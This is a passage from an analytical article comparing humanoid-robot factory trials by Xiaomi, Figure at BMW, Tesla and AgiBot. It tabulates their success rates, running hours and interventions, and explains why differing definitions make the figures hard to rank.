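| Xiaomi, loading nuts | 2 in March | 3 hours in March | 76 s in March | 98% in July | — | Xiaomi | No, own plant |
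| Xiaomi, sorting panels | 2 in November, plus a wheeled helper | 8 hours in November | — | 90% in July | None by standby staff in November | Xiaomi | No, own plant |
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal at BMW | — | Over 1,250 hours | 84 s (target) | Over 99% (target) | Zero per shift (target) | Figure and BMW | Commercial agreement, terms not given |
| Figure 03, sorting parts at BMW | — | — | — | — | — | Figure and BMW | Commercial agreement, terms not given |
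| Tesla Optimus, various factory tasks | — | — | — | — | Supervised, no count | Tesla and The Information | No, own plants |
| AgiBot A2-W, moving boxes at Fulin | Nearly 100 bought | 3-hour broadcast | — | "Almost zero errors" | — | AgiBot and Fulin | Yes |
| AgiBot G2, loading tablets at Longcheer | — | Over 64 hours | 19 to 20 s | Over 99.9% | — | AgiBot | — |

(The cycle time and success rate in the last row come from AgiBot's separate figures for the G2.)

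Xiaomi's nut station is the only car-factory job in the table for which a company says its robots achieved a numerical success rate close to 100%. The 99% in the Figure 02 row was a goal. Figure's running time is far longer than any other in the table, though, and BMW has confirmed the number of cars. No company gives both a success rate and a count of interventions for the same run, and a factory manager would need both to work out how much human help the robots require.

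Who pays also affects how much confidence the results deserve. Xiaomi develops the robots and owns the factory, so it can keep a trial going even if the robots cost more than they save. eWeek reported that the robotics unit had no outside revenue, which means no external customer has yet decided that the robots are worth paying for. BMW and Fulin, by contrast, had to decide whether another company's robots were worth having in their plants. Neither BMW nor Figure has published the price of their agreement, however, so it could still have been cheap or subsidised.

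### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Even a complete table couldn't be used to rank the companies, because they define a success differently. Figure counts a success only when its robot places three parts correctly. Xiaomi's two-sided operation probably requires at least two correctly placed parts, and AgiBot's G2 may need to place only one tablet.

Suppose one robot places each part correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. Its success rate would depend on how many parts make up an attempt:

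| Parts that must all be right | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99.0% |
| 2 | 0.99² | 98.0% |
| 3 | 0.99³ | 97.0% |

The robot performs equally well in all three rows. Figure's 99% target would require about 99.7% success on each sheet-metal part, or about one misplaced part in 300. Xiaomi's 98% would require 99% success on each nut if a cycle has two, or one misplaced nut in 100.

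The parts differ, so that would not make Figure's robots three times as good. Figure's robots had about 2 seconds to place the sheet metal, with an allowed error of 5 millimetres. Xiaomi hasn't published a tolerance for its nuts, but a splined nut on a magnetic pin probably needs closer alignment. But the sheet metal is larger and awkward to carry, and the robot has to walk with it. A soft console panel can bend differently each time, unlike a tablet, which is rigid.

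The companies also define human help differently. Figure defines an intervention as a pause or reset of the robot, so a worker picking up a dropped part while the robot kept going might not count. In Xiaomi's November trial, staff reportedly never stepped in, but a third robot cleared away fallen panels. Tesla's factory robots operate under supervision, but outsiders don't know what the supervisors do, so they can't tell how much of the work the robots do alone.

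The comparison also depends on the period measured. Figure's totals cover months of production, which must have included bad days as well as good ones, while the period behind Xiaomi's 98% is unknown. AgiBot reports less than 4% downtime, but a robot can operate almost all the time and still make many small mistakes.

### What each company disclosed

Xiaomi has been more open than its competitors about its robots' success rates. It published before-and-after results for one operation, compared the later result with a human pass rate, and admitted that its robots still failed at two newer jobs about one time in ten. The Figure and AgiBot accounts include no human pass rate. Xiaomi also described several causes of misplaced nuts and released a general version of the AI model it used in March.

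Figure published more than Xiaomi about how it defined success and how long its robots worked. It stated what counted as a correct cycle and as an intervention, gave the total hours and parts, and named the component that failed most often. Humanoid.guide noted that Xiaomi's July numbers left out the number of parts handled and the uptime, which is the kind of data Figure supplied. AgiBot gave output per shift and downtime, which are closer to what a factory uses to plan production.

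The comparison would be much better if Xiaomi published total cycles, running hours and interventions for the nut station, and Figure published the share of its roughly 30,000 cycles that met its own 99% standard. Figure probably has the data already, since it tracked these measures at BMW.
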